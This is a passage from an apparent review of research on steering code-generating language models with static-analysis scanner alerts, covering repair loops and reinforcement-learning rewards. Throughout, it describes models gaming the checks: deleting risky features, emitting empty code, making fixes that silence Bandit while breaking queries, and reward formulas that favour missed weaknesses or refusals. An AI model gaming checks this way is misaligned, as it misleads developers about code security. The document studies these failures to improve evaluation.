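| Other, such as missing imports | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 69 | 20 | 31 | 63 |
| Removed code, as a share of the total | 75% | 60% | 68% | 92% |
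| Removed code, as a share of all 146 | 36% | 8% | 14% | 40% |

The study reports the shares in the second-to-last row (60% to 92%). Because these cover only the programs that became scanner-clean and broke, they make SafeCoder look nearly as destructive as SVEN. But SafeCoder removed risky code in this way from only 12 of the 146 programs, compared with 52 for SVEN (last row).

SVEN left out risky operations almost as often as PromSec, although SVEN never receives an alert. Training on labelled code can evidently have the same effect. PromSec's 58 cases are therefore weak evidence that the model learned to delete code from the alerts, even though PromSec is the only method where that was possible.

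The methods sometimes made secure code insecure. When asked to copy data from one Excel file to another, Qwen2.5-Coder wrote code that used a data-analysis library and raised no alerts. With CodeGuard+, the model copied the file through a shell command that included the file names, which allows command injection. The most striking rate was for PromSec with DeepSeek-Coder on SecCodePLT+, where 24% of the working programs without alerts became working programs with alerts (10 of 41, inferred from the percentages for that group).

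### Scanner scores compared with security tests

Dai and colleagues' main results still rely on scanners to classify programs as secure. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) compared scanner verdicts with tests of both function and security. They ran SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on CodeSecEval, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The table gives their results as percentages of the programs each method should have produced. The last row is derived from the other rows.

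| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by CodeQL | 66.3 | 64.8 | 98.5 |
| Passed by Bandit | 61.2 | 54.6 | 80.7 |
| Passed by GPT-4o as judge | 7.0 | 10.1 | 20.6 |
| Passed the tests | 5.8 | 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Ran but failed the tests | 27.6 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| Did not run | 46.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |
| No program produced | 20.6 | 26.6 | 0.0 |

The columns are hard to compare because the methods used different models and tasks. SVEN ran on CodeGen models, SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B and PromSec on GPT-3.5-Turbo. PromSec also repairs existing code, while the other two complete it. The table also lacks results for the unmodified models, so it cannot show whether a method made its model better or worse.

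Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. They get these figures by dividing CodeQL's pass rate by the pass rate on the tests. For PromSec, 98.5 / 13.3 is about 7.4, and for SafeCoder, 64.8 / 3.0 is about 21.6. The ratio is a good reason not to treat a scanner score as the share of usable, secure programs. But it also counts every program that passed CodeQL and did not run, so it doesn't measure how many weaknesses CodeQL missed.

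One of PromSec's programs was supposed to read data from a web request, but it crashed because it treated the request as a dictionary when it was another kind of object. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all passed the program, and Tessa and colleagues agree that it contained no recognisable vulnerability. The program still adds to the "overestimate", even though the scanners made no security error.

Excluding the programs that did not run gives a better idea of how much the scanners could have missed. Of PromSec's programs, 40.0% ran and 13.3% passed the tests. Even if CodeQL passed every program that ran, its pass rate for those programs would be only 3.0 times the pass rate on the tests. The same calculation gives upper limits of 5.8 times for SVEN and 12.1 times for SafeCoder. These limits are still too high as estimates of missed weaknesses, because a program that runs can fail the tests by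 giving a wrong answer.

Tessa and colleagues also give a stricter "consensus" rate, which counts a program only if CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the tests all pass it. The consensus rate therefore cannot be higher than the test rate. Yet the published consensus rates are 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec, all above the test rates of 5.8%, 3.0% and 13.3%. The first two nearly equal the shares of programs that GPT-4o passed, which suggests that the calculation left out the tests.

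CodeQL passed 98.5% of PromSec's Python programs, probably because it rarely flags short Python programs, with or without PromSec. Tessa and colleagues suggest that PromSec's repairs optimise for static analysers, but CodeQL gave PromSec no feedback. The feedback for Python came from Bandit, which passed only 80.7% of the programs. Testing whether PromSec learned to satisfy Bandit would require comparing it with unmodified GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same tasks, and that comparison is missing.

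## Scanner alerts as feedback while code is written and repaired

A repair loop returns a scanner's alerts to the model that wrote the code, so that the model can fix problems before anyone uses the program. The basic version works as follows:

1. The model writes a program for the task.
2. A scanner checks the program.
3. If the scanner raises alerts, a script sends them to the model together with the program.
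4. The model rewrites the program.
5. The scanner checks the new version, and the loop repeats until no alerts remain or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

In *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?*, Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues (2023) built an early loop of this kind around Bandit. Their method, Feedback-Driven Security Patching (FDSP), adds a planning step in which the model reads Bandit's report and proposes several repairs. The model then tries each repair for a limited number of rounds, and FDSP stops at the first version on which Bandit raises no alert.

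Using Bandit both to guide the model and to score it is circular, so a later Bandit scan mainly shows how often the loop reached its stopping point. A program counts as a success whether the model removed the weakness, rewrote it in a form that Bandit has no rule for, or broke the program.

Alrashedy and colleagues also scanned the results with CodeQL, which they did not use to give the model feedback. The table shows the share of GPT-4's programs that each scanner flagged on PythonSecurityEval, their set of 470 tasks collected from Stack Overflow.

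| Version of the code | Flagged by Bandit | Flagged by CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 40.2% | 17.9% |
| After a plain request to fix any security issue | 25.1% | 9.6% |
| After feedback from Bandit | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| After FDSP | 7.4% | 7.7% |

FDSP beat the plain request by 17.7 percentage points when measured with Bandit, but by only 1.9 points when measured with CodeQL, which showed that the plain request alone had achieved most of the improvement. Across all nine combinations of three models and three task sets, Bandit flagged less code after FDSP than after the plain request, but CodeQL flagged more in three.

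CodeQL is only a rough check here because it misses many weaknesses in single functions. The study also had no functional tests, and Alrashedy and colleagues acknowledge that the repairs may have broken some programs.

### A loop that also runs tests

Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, added tests to the loop. GPT-4o worked on the same 470 tasks for up to ten rounds, with feedback from Bandit and from Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and poor style. Each alert had a weight, from 3 for any Pylint message to 30 for a high-severity Bandit alert. A new version replaced the old one if its total weight was no higher, but a version that failed the tests never replaced one that passed.

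The share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from about 44% to between 13% and 15%, depending on how many alerts the model received at a time. The share that passed the tests rose from about 37% to 47%.

Bandit and the tests both helped decide which versions to keep and then supplied the final figures, so neither figure comes from an independent check. The model also received the error messages from failed tests, and the replacement rule prevented the pass rate from falling. The result still shows that a loop can clear many alerts without losing programs that pass their tests. But the study has no comparison without scanner feedback, so the alerts may have contributed nothing to the higher pass rate.

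One published repair shows what a Bandit score can hide. The task is to count the rows in a database table, and Bandit flagged GPT-4o's first draft because it inserted the table's name into the text of the query. GPT-4o replaced that line with this one:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder that the database fills in later. SQLite, the database used here, allows placeholders for values but not for table names, so the query always fails. The function catches the error and returns nothing. Blyth and colleagues count the alert as resolved, although the fix is empty compliance.

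GPT-4 had avoided this mistake when Alrashedy and colleagues gave it a similar function. In one proposal, it wrote that placeholders do not work for table names and suggested a list of approved names instead. This repair would be sound, but Bandit would probably still flag it, because its rule checks how the program builds the query, not whether the name is on a list. A loop that aims for zero alerts can therefore select the broken version over the sound one. The tests in Blyth and colleagues' loop prevent this only if an earlier version passed them, and most first drafts did not.

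### Seven strategies with an independent check

Lunghi and colleagues compared seven ways of producing a program and judged the results without the scanners that had guided the models:

- The baseline writes each program once, with no feedback.
- Self-Refine asks the model to criticise and rewrite its own program until it finds nothing more to fix. It uses no scanner.
- FDSP works as described above, with Bandit.
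- FDSP (Semgrep) is the same method with Semgrep in place of Bandit.
- PromSec uses Bandit's results to steer its rewrites but never shows the model an alert.
- Comment runs Semgrep each time the model finishes a line. If there is an alert, it deletes the code back to the start of the current block, inserts a comment that names the issue to avoid, and lets the model continue.
- Steering also scans after each line, but it deletes everything from the flagged line onwards and adds the alert to the prompt. It includes a recommendation that GPT-5.2 wrote in advance for each rule, and tells the model to ignore the recommendation if it conflicts with the task.

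The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, and the tasks came from SecEvalPlus, BaxBench and RiskyPy. The table shows each strategy's change from the baseline on RiskyPy, in percentage points. "Clean" is the share of all programs that work and are scanner-clean, and "secure" is the joint rate according to the model judge. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

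| Strategy | Qwen 14B, clean | Qwen 14B, secure | Qwen 72B, clean | Qwen 72B, secure | DeepSeek, clean | DeepSeek, secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −9.1 | +16.4* | +11.0* |
| FDSP | +27.4* | −4.1 | +27.9* | −4.1 | +43.8* | +13.7* |
| FDSP (Semgrep) | +28.8* | −4.1 | +29.7* | −4.6 | +48.4* | +9.1 |
| PromSec | −16.4* | −30.1* | −7.8* | −23.3* | −1.8 | −7.8 |
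| Comment | +24.7* | 0.0 | +28.8* | +0.5 | +12.3* | −6.8 |
| Steering | +21.9* | −2.7 | +25.1* | −4.1 | +47.0* | +11.9* |

Comment, Steering and the two versions of FDSP show the model the alerts. Testing each with three models gives twelve comparisons. The share of working, scanner-clean programs rose significantly in all twelve, by an average of 30.5 points. The joint rate rose by an average of only 0.4 points. It rose significantly in two comparisons, both with DeepSeek, and fell in seven, none significantly.

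### How much of the gap comes from false alarms and broken programs

The gap does not mean that models hid weaknesses in 30% of the programs, because the scanner measure had far more room to rise. RiskyPy consists of tasks that tend to trigger alerts, so only 10–19% of the baseline programs worked and raised no alerts, while 32–53% worked and were secure. Many of the alerts were also false, and clearing those raises the scanner score without improving security.

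Broken programs widen the gap further. Steering, for example, lowered the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked from 96.3% to 82.2%, and some of the programs it broke had been secure.

A rough calculation shows how much these two effects explain. Let *C* be the rise in the share of programs that work and are scanner-clean, *L* the fall in the share that work, and *p* the share of flagged working programs that were insecure at the start. Suppose that the model truly repairs the program whenever it clears a correct alert, and that it clears alerts and breaks programs equally often whether the alerts are correct or false. Suppose also that programs without alerts stay as they are. The joint rate should then change by

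$$pC - (1-p)L$$

For Steering on RiskyPy, this gives:

| Model | *p* | *C* | *L* | Expected change in joint rate | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 47.6% | 47.0 | 14.1 | +15.0 | +11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2% | 25.1 | 20.0 | +7.6 | −4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0% | 21.9 | 15.1 | +7.1 | −2.7 |

DeepSeek gained 47.0 points on the scanner measure and 11.9 points on the independent one, and false alarms and broken programs account for nearly all of the difference. For the Qwen models, the joint rate ended about ten points lower than false alarms and broken programs would predict. Some alerts may have disappeared while the weakness remained, and some programs had other weaknesses that the scanner never reported.

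Lunghi and colleagues' outcome classes support the same conclusion. On RiskyPy, each model silenced the alert in 8.6–12.1% of cases. DeepSeek solved the problem in 25.0% of cases, Qwen2.5-72B in 6.5% and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B in 1.5%. Both Qwen models therefore silenced the alert more often than they solved the problem. The silencing rates are upper limits because they include programs with unrelated weaknesses.

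The judge disagreed with the two engineers often enough that random errors in its verdicts could make a true gain look only about half as large. This version of RiskyPy also has just 73 tasks, so a real improvement of a few points could easily miss statistical significance. The ten comparisons without a significant gain therefore do not rule out small improvements. But random errors that halve a gain cannot explain why an average rise of 30.5 points on one measure is only 0.4 points on the other.

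### What the scanner added for DeepSeek

DeepSeek's results on RiskyPy are the best evidence that scanner feedback can help, but they also show that a model can do almost as well without it. The table gives costs as multiples of the baseline's cost.

| Strategy | Works | Works, scanner-clean | Works, secure | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.3% | 10.0% | 52.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
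| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 26.5% | 63.5% | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 53.9% | 66.2% | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| FDSP (Semgrep) | 71.7% | 58.4% | 61.6% | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 8.2% | 44.7% | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| Comment | 81.3% | 22.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 57.1% | 64.4% | 1.7 | 9.6 |

Steering raised the joint rate from 52.5% to 64.4%, and Self-Refine, which used no scanner, raised it to 63.5%. Scanner-based evaluation would have made Steering look more than twice as good, with 57.1% of its programs working and free of scanner alerts, against 26.5% for Self-Refine.

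Steering's clearer advantage is that it used less than a tenth of Self-Refine's output tokens (the units of text that a model produces and providers charge for), because it discards and rewrites only part of a program. It saved less time, since DeepSeek generates text quickly and the repeated scans and restarts take up most of the running time. FDSP finished sooner than Steering on this model.

Comment received the same kind of alerts as Steering but lowered the joint rate to 45.7%. Steering's advantage may come partly from the recommendations GPT-5.2 wrote, which contain advice that the scanner does not supply. Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They did not test a version that simply told the model to write secure code. Such an instruction lowered the number of reported findings by about a third in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), an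 experiment with 400 AI-generated web applications.

Scanner feedback was less useful to the models on the other two benchmarks. On SecEvalPlus, Steering raised DeepSeek's joint rate from 31.4% to 34.8%, which was not statistically significant. Scanners flagged only 2.9% of the baseline programs on that benchmark, so even resolving every alert perfectly could hardly have produced a larger gain.

### Alerts that contradict the task

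Steering with Semgrep's alerts did clear harm on BaxBench, where the specification requires a network address that Semgrep flags. The share of DeepSeek's applications that Semgrep flagged fell from 34.1% to 3.6%, and the share that attackers could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but many applications had become unreachable. The share that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the joint rate fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

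As noted earlier, the models removed the required address in 79 of 83 cases, even though they were told to put the task first. Two of the three models never kept the address. The results with FDSP were even worse. None of the Qwen models' applications worked, and only 2.4% of DeepSeek's did.

The 79 cases all concern one rule and one requirement, so they don't show how often models obey other alerts that contradict a task. DeepSeek complied less often with the rule against requesting web addresses known only at run time, and kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of those cases. The instruction to put the task first evidently works sometimes, but not reliably enough to protect a program from a false alarm. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing such alerts before they reach the model.

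### Which rules helped

Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted Steering. The table gives results, pooled across all three benchmarks, for the four most common rules that flag a risky operation that has a safer substitute.

| What the rule flags | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's standard XML parser | 0 solved, 2 broke, of 33 | 9 solved, 6 broke, of 99 | 30 solved, 2 broke, of 99 |
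| `eval` | 0 solved, 6 broke, of 19 | 2 solved, 23 broke, of 63 | 21 solved, 0 broke, of 33 |
| `pickle` | 1 solved, 4 broke, of 6 | 3 solved, 6 broke, of 14 | 7 solved, 2 broke, of 12 |
| Shell commands | 0 solved, 5 broke, of 18 | 1 solved, 3 broke, of 48 | 4 solved, 5 broke, of 45 |

The XML rule is the only one where more than one model solved more cases than it broke. The repair is simple because the safer parser `defusedxml` can replace the standard one with few other changes. Removing `eval` is harder. If a calculator program uses it to evaluate formulas the user types, the model has to write its own code to evaluate them. DeepSeek usually managed this, while the Qwen models often removed the call and left a program that no longer worked.

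Model size explains little of this difference, since Qwen2.5-72B has about five times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and had similar trouble. The counts are also less reliable than they appear, because DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B ran every task three times, so 99 cases may represent only 33 different tasks.

*Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a similar pattern with larger programs. Repair loops helped most when the feedback was specific and the model could make a local change in one file. When a repair affected several files, later rounds often had to fix the side effects of earlier ones.

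### A small gain that hidden tests confirmed

Le and colleagues obtained a more favourable result with CodeQL. They gave GPT-5.4-mini up to five rounds to write and repair programs for CWEval's 119 tasks, and compared several sources of feedback. Each source reported the share of programs that it considered secure, while the benchmark's own functional and security tests remained hidden from the loop. The changes from the first round to the fifth, in percentage points, were:

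| Source of feedback | Reported gain | Change in joint rate on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A model that judges the source code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| Security tests that a model wrote | +11.8 | −1.7 |

With CodeQL's feedback, the gain measured by the hidden tests was slightly larger than the reported gain. This can happen because a rewrite can also fix a bug or weakness that CodeQL had not reported. With the model judge, the reported gain was three times as large, but the joint rate did not change, so static analysers are not the only source of feedback that can overstate progress. Le and colleagues' own method, FALCON, runs attacks against the program and raised the joint rate by 25.2 points.

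The gain with CodeQL was eight programs: three in Python, two each in Go and JavaScript, one in C++ and none in C. With the model judge there was no net gain, because a gain of six programs in Python was offset by losses of four in C++ and two in Go.

A net gain of eight programs is modest evidence that the feedback helped. If eight improved and none got worse, chance would produce a result this one-sided less than 1% of the time. If twelve improved and four got worse, chance would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time. The published rates do not show which happened. The experiment also had no group in which the model revised its code without feedback, so some of the gain might have occurred anyway.

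### Why the two studies differ

The results conflict less than the headline figures suggest. DeepSeek's joint rate rose by 9 to 14 points with three of the four strategies that showed it alerts, gains at least as large as the one in Le and colleagues' experiment. The Qwen models, which date from 2024, account for most of the failures in the other study. A newer model such as GPT-5.4-mini may be better at making repairs without breaking the program.

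The alerts also distinguished insecure code from secure code better on CWEval than on RiskyPy. On CWEval, CodeQL flagged insecure code almost twice as often as secure code (34% against 18%), although Le and colleagues measured this on programs by other models. On RiskyPy, Semgrep and Bandit together flagged DeepSeek's insecure programs only 1.1 times as often as its secure ones. Many of the RiskyPy alerts were therefore false alarms, and clearing them could raise the scanner score steeply with little effect on security. CodeQL raised far fewer alerts on CWEval, so its score had less room to improve by more than the hidden test results did.

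Differences in the tasks and the independent checks may matter too. Every CWEval task has a known solution that is both secure and working, which isn't guaranteed for RiskyPy tasks. CWEval's tests check for the weakness that the task targets, while RiskyPy's judge checks for anything exploitable. If a model repairs the flagged weakness but leaves another, its code may pass the tests and fail the judge's check.

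These explanations are hard to separate because the studies used different models, scanners and task sets. Running CodeQL and Semgrep with the same model on both task sets would show how much each factor contributes.

### Equal budgets and coding agents

A loop also gives the model more attempts than a single draft does, and extra attempts can help by themselves. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, compared ten code-improvement techniques against an alternative that used the same number of model calls. The model wrote several separate programs, and a ranking formula that included static-analysis results picked one. A feedback loop with a static analyser beat this alternative only on the number of issues its own analyser counted. A model judge rated the loop's code lower for all four models tested.

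The loop also reduced the share of correct programs on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, by up to 9.94 points compared with a single draft. Correctness did not fall on problems from programming contests held after the models' training ended, so the loss may be specific to HumanEval+, which the models had probably seen in training. Kadam's issue counts cover maintainability as well as security, but a wider comparison of 66 techniques found the same problem with security in particular, as the techniques lowered the number of scanner alerts far more often than they raised the share of code that was both working and secure.

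Coding agents can run a scanner themselves and decide what to do with the results. In principle, this should help them reject false alarms, but there is little evidence so far. *Security in a Workflow* (Basu and Staron, 2026) tested a team of agents on 25 known vulnerabilities in C projects, with and without CodeQL. For the best model, access to CodeQL lowered correct diagnoses from 44% to 31% and correct repairs from 19% to 13%. In a few cases, CodeQL's output misled the diagnosing agent, even though the agent had instructions to check the alerts against the code.

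Those percentages cannot all be shares of 25 vulnerabilities, but they fit 16 cases, in which correct diagnoses would have dropped from seven to five and correct repairs from three to two. Agents with CodeQL were slightly better at finding the exact vulnerable lines, at 56% compared with 52%. The study is not firm evidence that CodeQL harms agents in general, but it shows that access to a scanner does not guarantee better repairs.

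Repairs can also introduce new alerts. In Blyth and colleagues' loop, 5% of the revisions added security issues. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum, 2026) tracked individual security checks while models repaired configuration files for cloud services. In 13.8% of scenarios, at least one check passed and then failed after a later repair. However, most of these apparent setbacks came from how the checks counted files that configure several resources at once. Even tracking every alert from round to round can therefore give a wrong result about whether the model has made the code less secure.

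## Scanner findings as a training reward

Training on scanner findings changes the model itself, whereas a repair loop changes only the program being repaired. What the model learns from the findings, including any incorrect ones, therefore carries over to code it later writes without a scanner. Developers can use the findings to select training examples or to score programs the model generates during training.

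### Choosing examples with a scanner

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers, and a scanner is an easy way to choose them. PurpCode, the training method of Liu and colleagues, uses Amazon's scanner CodeGuru at two points. To build tasks meant to elicit insecure code, the researchers collected 91,974 pieces of possibly vulnerable code and kept the 7,288 that CodeGuru flagged. Another model turned these into programming requests. The model being trained then answered each request eight times, with security rules in its prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on an answer that CodeGuru passed, if there was one.

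Choosing the tasks this way limits what the model can learn. Of the candidates, 8,005 came from a database of known vulnerabilities in real Python projects, and CodeGuru flagged only 24% of them. This figure is at best a rough estimate of CodeGuru's recall, since some of the extracts may not show the flaw and some of the alerts may concern a different problem. A weakness that CodeGuru cannot detect will rarely become a training task. If CodeGuru passes an insecure answer, the model is trained to imitate it.

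In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) used CodeQL to check repaired versions of vulnerable code and inspected a sample by hand. Their 7-billion-parameter model's joint rate on CWEval's C and C++ tasks rose from 28.9% to 38.5%. But the reward in its later training came from a teacher model, so the gain is little evidence about scanners.

### From alerts to a reward

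Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model writes programs, a formula scores them, and each update makes high-scoring programs more likely. Static analysis has had a place in such formulas for some years: *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023) used a compiler's checks as part of the feedback. A common form today is

$$r = (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{func}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{sec}}$$

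Here $r_{\text{func}}$ is the share of unit tests that the program passes, $r_{\text{sec}}$ is 1 if the scanner raises no alert and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the weight of security.

Several of the systems below use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model writes a group of programs for the same task and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the program's advantage:

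$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the program's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes programs like this one more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that a group of four programs includes one example of each kind of scanner error and one correct alert.

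| Program | Tests passed | Alert | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, but has a weakness the scanner misses | 100% | No | 1.0 | +1.4 |
| Leaves out the risky feature | 60% | No | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Works and is secure, but triggers a false alarm | 100% | Yes | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| Works, but has a weakness the scanner catches | 100% | Yes | 0.5 | −0.9 |

The mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.21. The update favours the program with the missed weakness most, and it discourages the only working, secure program as strongly as the one with the detected weakness. Adding a working, secure program with no alert would not correct this, because it would earn 1.0, the same as the program with the missed weakness.

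Most real groups would not contain every kind of error, so the average effect depends on the scanner's error rates. On CWEval, CodeQL flagged 34% of insecure code and 18% of secure code. With those rates and λ = 0.5, working programs would receive an average reward of 0.83 if insecure and 0.91 if secure. Working code in a form that CodeQL never flags would receive 1.0 whether or not it was secure. Starting from typical insecure code, a model would gain about twice as much reward by switching to such a form (0.17) as by switching to typical secure code (0.08).

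If a scanner has no rule for missing access checks, programs with and without the check earn the same reward, so training favours neither. The danger is greater when a scanner catches one version of a weakness but misses another, as the CodeQL rule that Peng and colleagues examined did. Training then moves the model from the version that triggers an alert to the one that does not.

The value of λ determines how well deletion pays. A program that passes a share *q* of its tests and raises no alert earns more than a fully working program with an alert if

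$$q > \frac{1-2\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.2, the stripped-down program would have to pass more than three quarters of its tests to score higher than a working program with a false alarm. With λ = 0.5, it would only have to pass one test, and an empty function that passes none scores 0.5, the same as the working program with the false alarm.

A designer can remove this incentive by counting the security term only when a program passes all its tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes similar rewards that count secondary qualities only once the code works. In the group above, the stripped-down program would then earn 0.3, and its advantage would fall from +0.5 to −1.1. Functional tests can stop a model from deleting features in this way, but they cannot correct the scanner's misses, and the advantage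 of the program with the missed weakness would rise from +1.4 to +1.6.

### Empty programs and refusals

A model can earn a reward for avoiding scanner alerts by writing no code, since an empty program raises none. REAL, the system in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), originally rewarded only the absence of alerts, and in early experiments on CyberSecEval tasks the model learned to produce empty code or comments. Yao and colleagues therefore added unit tests to the reward, along with a penalty of −1 for code that does not run.

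An experiment that used each reward alone shows what the tests contributed. The figures are for a 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder on 164 held-out Python tasks from SecCodePLT+. SecCodePLT+ here means REAL's extension of SecCodePLT, which is different from the one Dai and colleagues built under the same name.

| Reward used in training | Passes unit tests | Passes REAL's detector | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
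| None (untrained) | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% |
| Unit tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| Detector only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% |
| Both | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% |

Training on the detector alone made smaller models write less working code, but not this model. The share of programs that passed their tests fell from 28.0% to 15.9% for the 3B model and from 12.8% to 7.3% for the 0.5B model. A scanner reward without tests is therefore risky, but it does not always have this effect.

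Leaving security out of the reward also caused problems. On SafeSQL, a set of database tasks that Yao and colleagues built, training with unit tests as the only reward cut the share of the 7B model's programs that passed the detector from 88% to 6%. Much of this drop probably reflects real weaknesses, because SQL injection usually leaves a clear path from user input to query that data-flow analysis can follow.

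PurpCode, by Liu and colleagues, handles the empty-code problem differently. For security tasks, it gives a reward of 1 only if the answer contains code and CodeGuru passes it. Flagged code earns 0, and a refusal earns 0.8 because the model should refuse malicious requests and because refusing is better than writing vulnerable code.

Under this scheme, code with a probability *p* of passing CodeGuru earns an average reward of *p*, so refusing earns more when *p* is below 0.8. That would include harmless tasks on which CodeGuru raises false alarms more than a fifth of the time. To counter this, Liu and colleagues also trained the model on ordinary programming problems and on basic security questions, where refusing earned nothing. This seems to have worked. On 589 harmless coding requests, the share that a 14B version answered with code that passed CodeGuru rose from 84.7% to 97.3% during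 reinforcement learning.

### A learned detector in place of a scanner

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, which presents a system called SecCoderX, rejects static analysers altogether for this kind of training because the tools cover a fixed list of weaknesses, they are too slow to check thousands of programs at every training step, and many of them need code that compiles.

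Yao and colleagues' experience supports the objection about coverage. They found CodeQL "unexpectedly ineffective" on their tasks and wrote their own detector. Scanning speed depends on the set-up. Scanners spend much of their running time starting up, so Liu and colleagues put many programs into each scan, and CodeGuru then checked thousands in under a minute.

SecCoderX uses an 8-billion-parameter language model as its detector and specifies which CWE type to look for. Across four benchmarks, the detector averaged 59% precision and 81% recall. If half of the test programs were vulnerable, its false positive rate would be about 56%. On the PrimeVul benchmark, precision was only 50%, so under the same assumption the detector flagged secure and vulnerable code about equally often. The detector outperformed the static analysers in the same study, but a reward based on it would still contain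 many errors.

The system has no unit tests to protect against empty code. It instead compares each program with the one that the model wrote for the same task before training:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

The format term is 1 for a properly marked code block. The vulnerability term is 2 if the detector considers the program secure and 0 otherwise. The length term is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or longer. The last term, $r_{\text{ast}}$, is the similarity between the two programs' syntax trees, from 0 to 1. The following rewards use illustrative similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0 for the three programs that the detector passes.

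| Program | Detector's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Similar length and structure | Secure | 7.6 |
| Original program, weakness unchanged | Insecure | 2.0 |
| Correct repair, 40% shorter | Secure | 1.0 |
| Empty | Secure | −3.0 |

The formula discourages empty code, but it also rewards a correct repair less than leaving the weakness in place if the repair shortens the program by 40%. A program that no longer works can still get a reward of 7.6 if its length and structure are close to the original's.

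When the researchers removed the length term, the functionality score rose by 0.8 points and the security score fell by 5.7. So the term evidently does more than prevent empty code, which the other terms may have been enough to prevent in this experiment.

### Rewards that cannot tell programs apart

If a scanner returns the same result for every program, the model learns nothing about security from it. Under GRPO, a constant security term adds the same amount to every reward in the group, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group mean.

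In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a 1.3B model on programming-contest problems, with a reward that gave a weight of 0.6 to functional correctness and 0.4 to security, measured with Bandit. They gave partial credit for code that parses, runs or prints anything, so that the model could still learn when it failed every test. They evaluated four versions of the model on 20 problems each. Bandit raised no alerts on any of the programs, so the security term was always at its maximum and could not distinguish between the versions.

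The average combined reward was 0.40 for three versions and 0.41 for the fourth. A program earns 0.4 for having no alerts, even if it does nothing useful, so this constant made up almost all of the reported reward. For one version, 17 of the 20 programs did not parse. The best version passed at least one test on one problem. Sijwali and Saha describe the experiment as a pilot and acknowledge that the security term had no meaningful effect on the comparison.

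Their earlier comparison of three untrained models shows how such a reward could mislead. DeepSeek-6.7B wrote valid Python in 83.4% of cases and StarCoder2-7B in 20.2%, but Bandit found no issues in 96.3% and 99.7% of cases, respectively. Bandit has to parse a file before it can check it, which probably explains why the model that wrote the most broken code looked the most secure. Contest problems also rarely call for the risky operations Bandit looks for.

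### Who judged the trained models

REAL's best results were measured with the same detector used in its training. On SecCodePLT+, the 7B model's joint rate rose from 11.0% to 61.6%, but "secure" here means that REAL's detector raised no alert. The separate unit tests confirm that the model learned to write far more working code, but they cannot show how much of the security gain is genuine.

Yao and colleagues designed the detector to report weaknesses comprehensively, even though this causes more false alarms. Results from ordinary fine-tuning suggest that false alarms may be common. When the 7B model was fine-tuned on the benchmark's own secure solutions, it passed the unit tests on 86.6% of the tasks, but only 51.2% of its programs passed the detector. Either the model often failed to copy the secure part of the solutions or the detector flagged many secure programs. If false alarms were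 the main cause, part of REAL's lead over fine-tuning came from learning to avoid them.

The same problem affects a comparison of the detector and security tests as rewards. The 7B model trained with the detector reached a joint rate of 61.6%, compared with 31.7% for the one trained with security tests. But the detector was also used to score both models, which favours the one trained with it. The detector-trained model also passed more unit tests (75.6% compared with 63.4%), and that result does not depend on the detector's scoring.

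Some of what the models learned was sound. In one published example, a small model at first inserted a user's input directly into the text of a database query and joined two search conditions with "and" where the task required "or". During training it switched to placeholders, which both satisfied the detector and removed the weakness, and later it corrected the condition.

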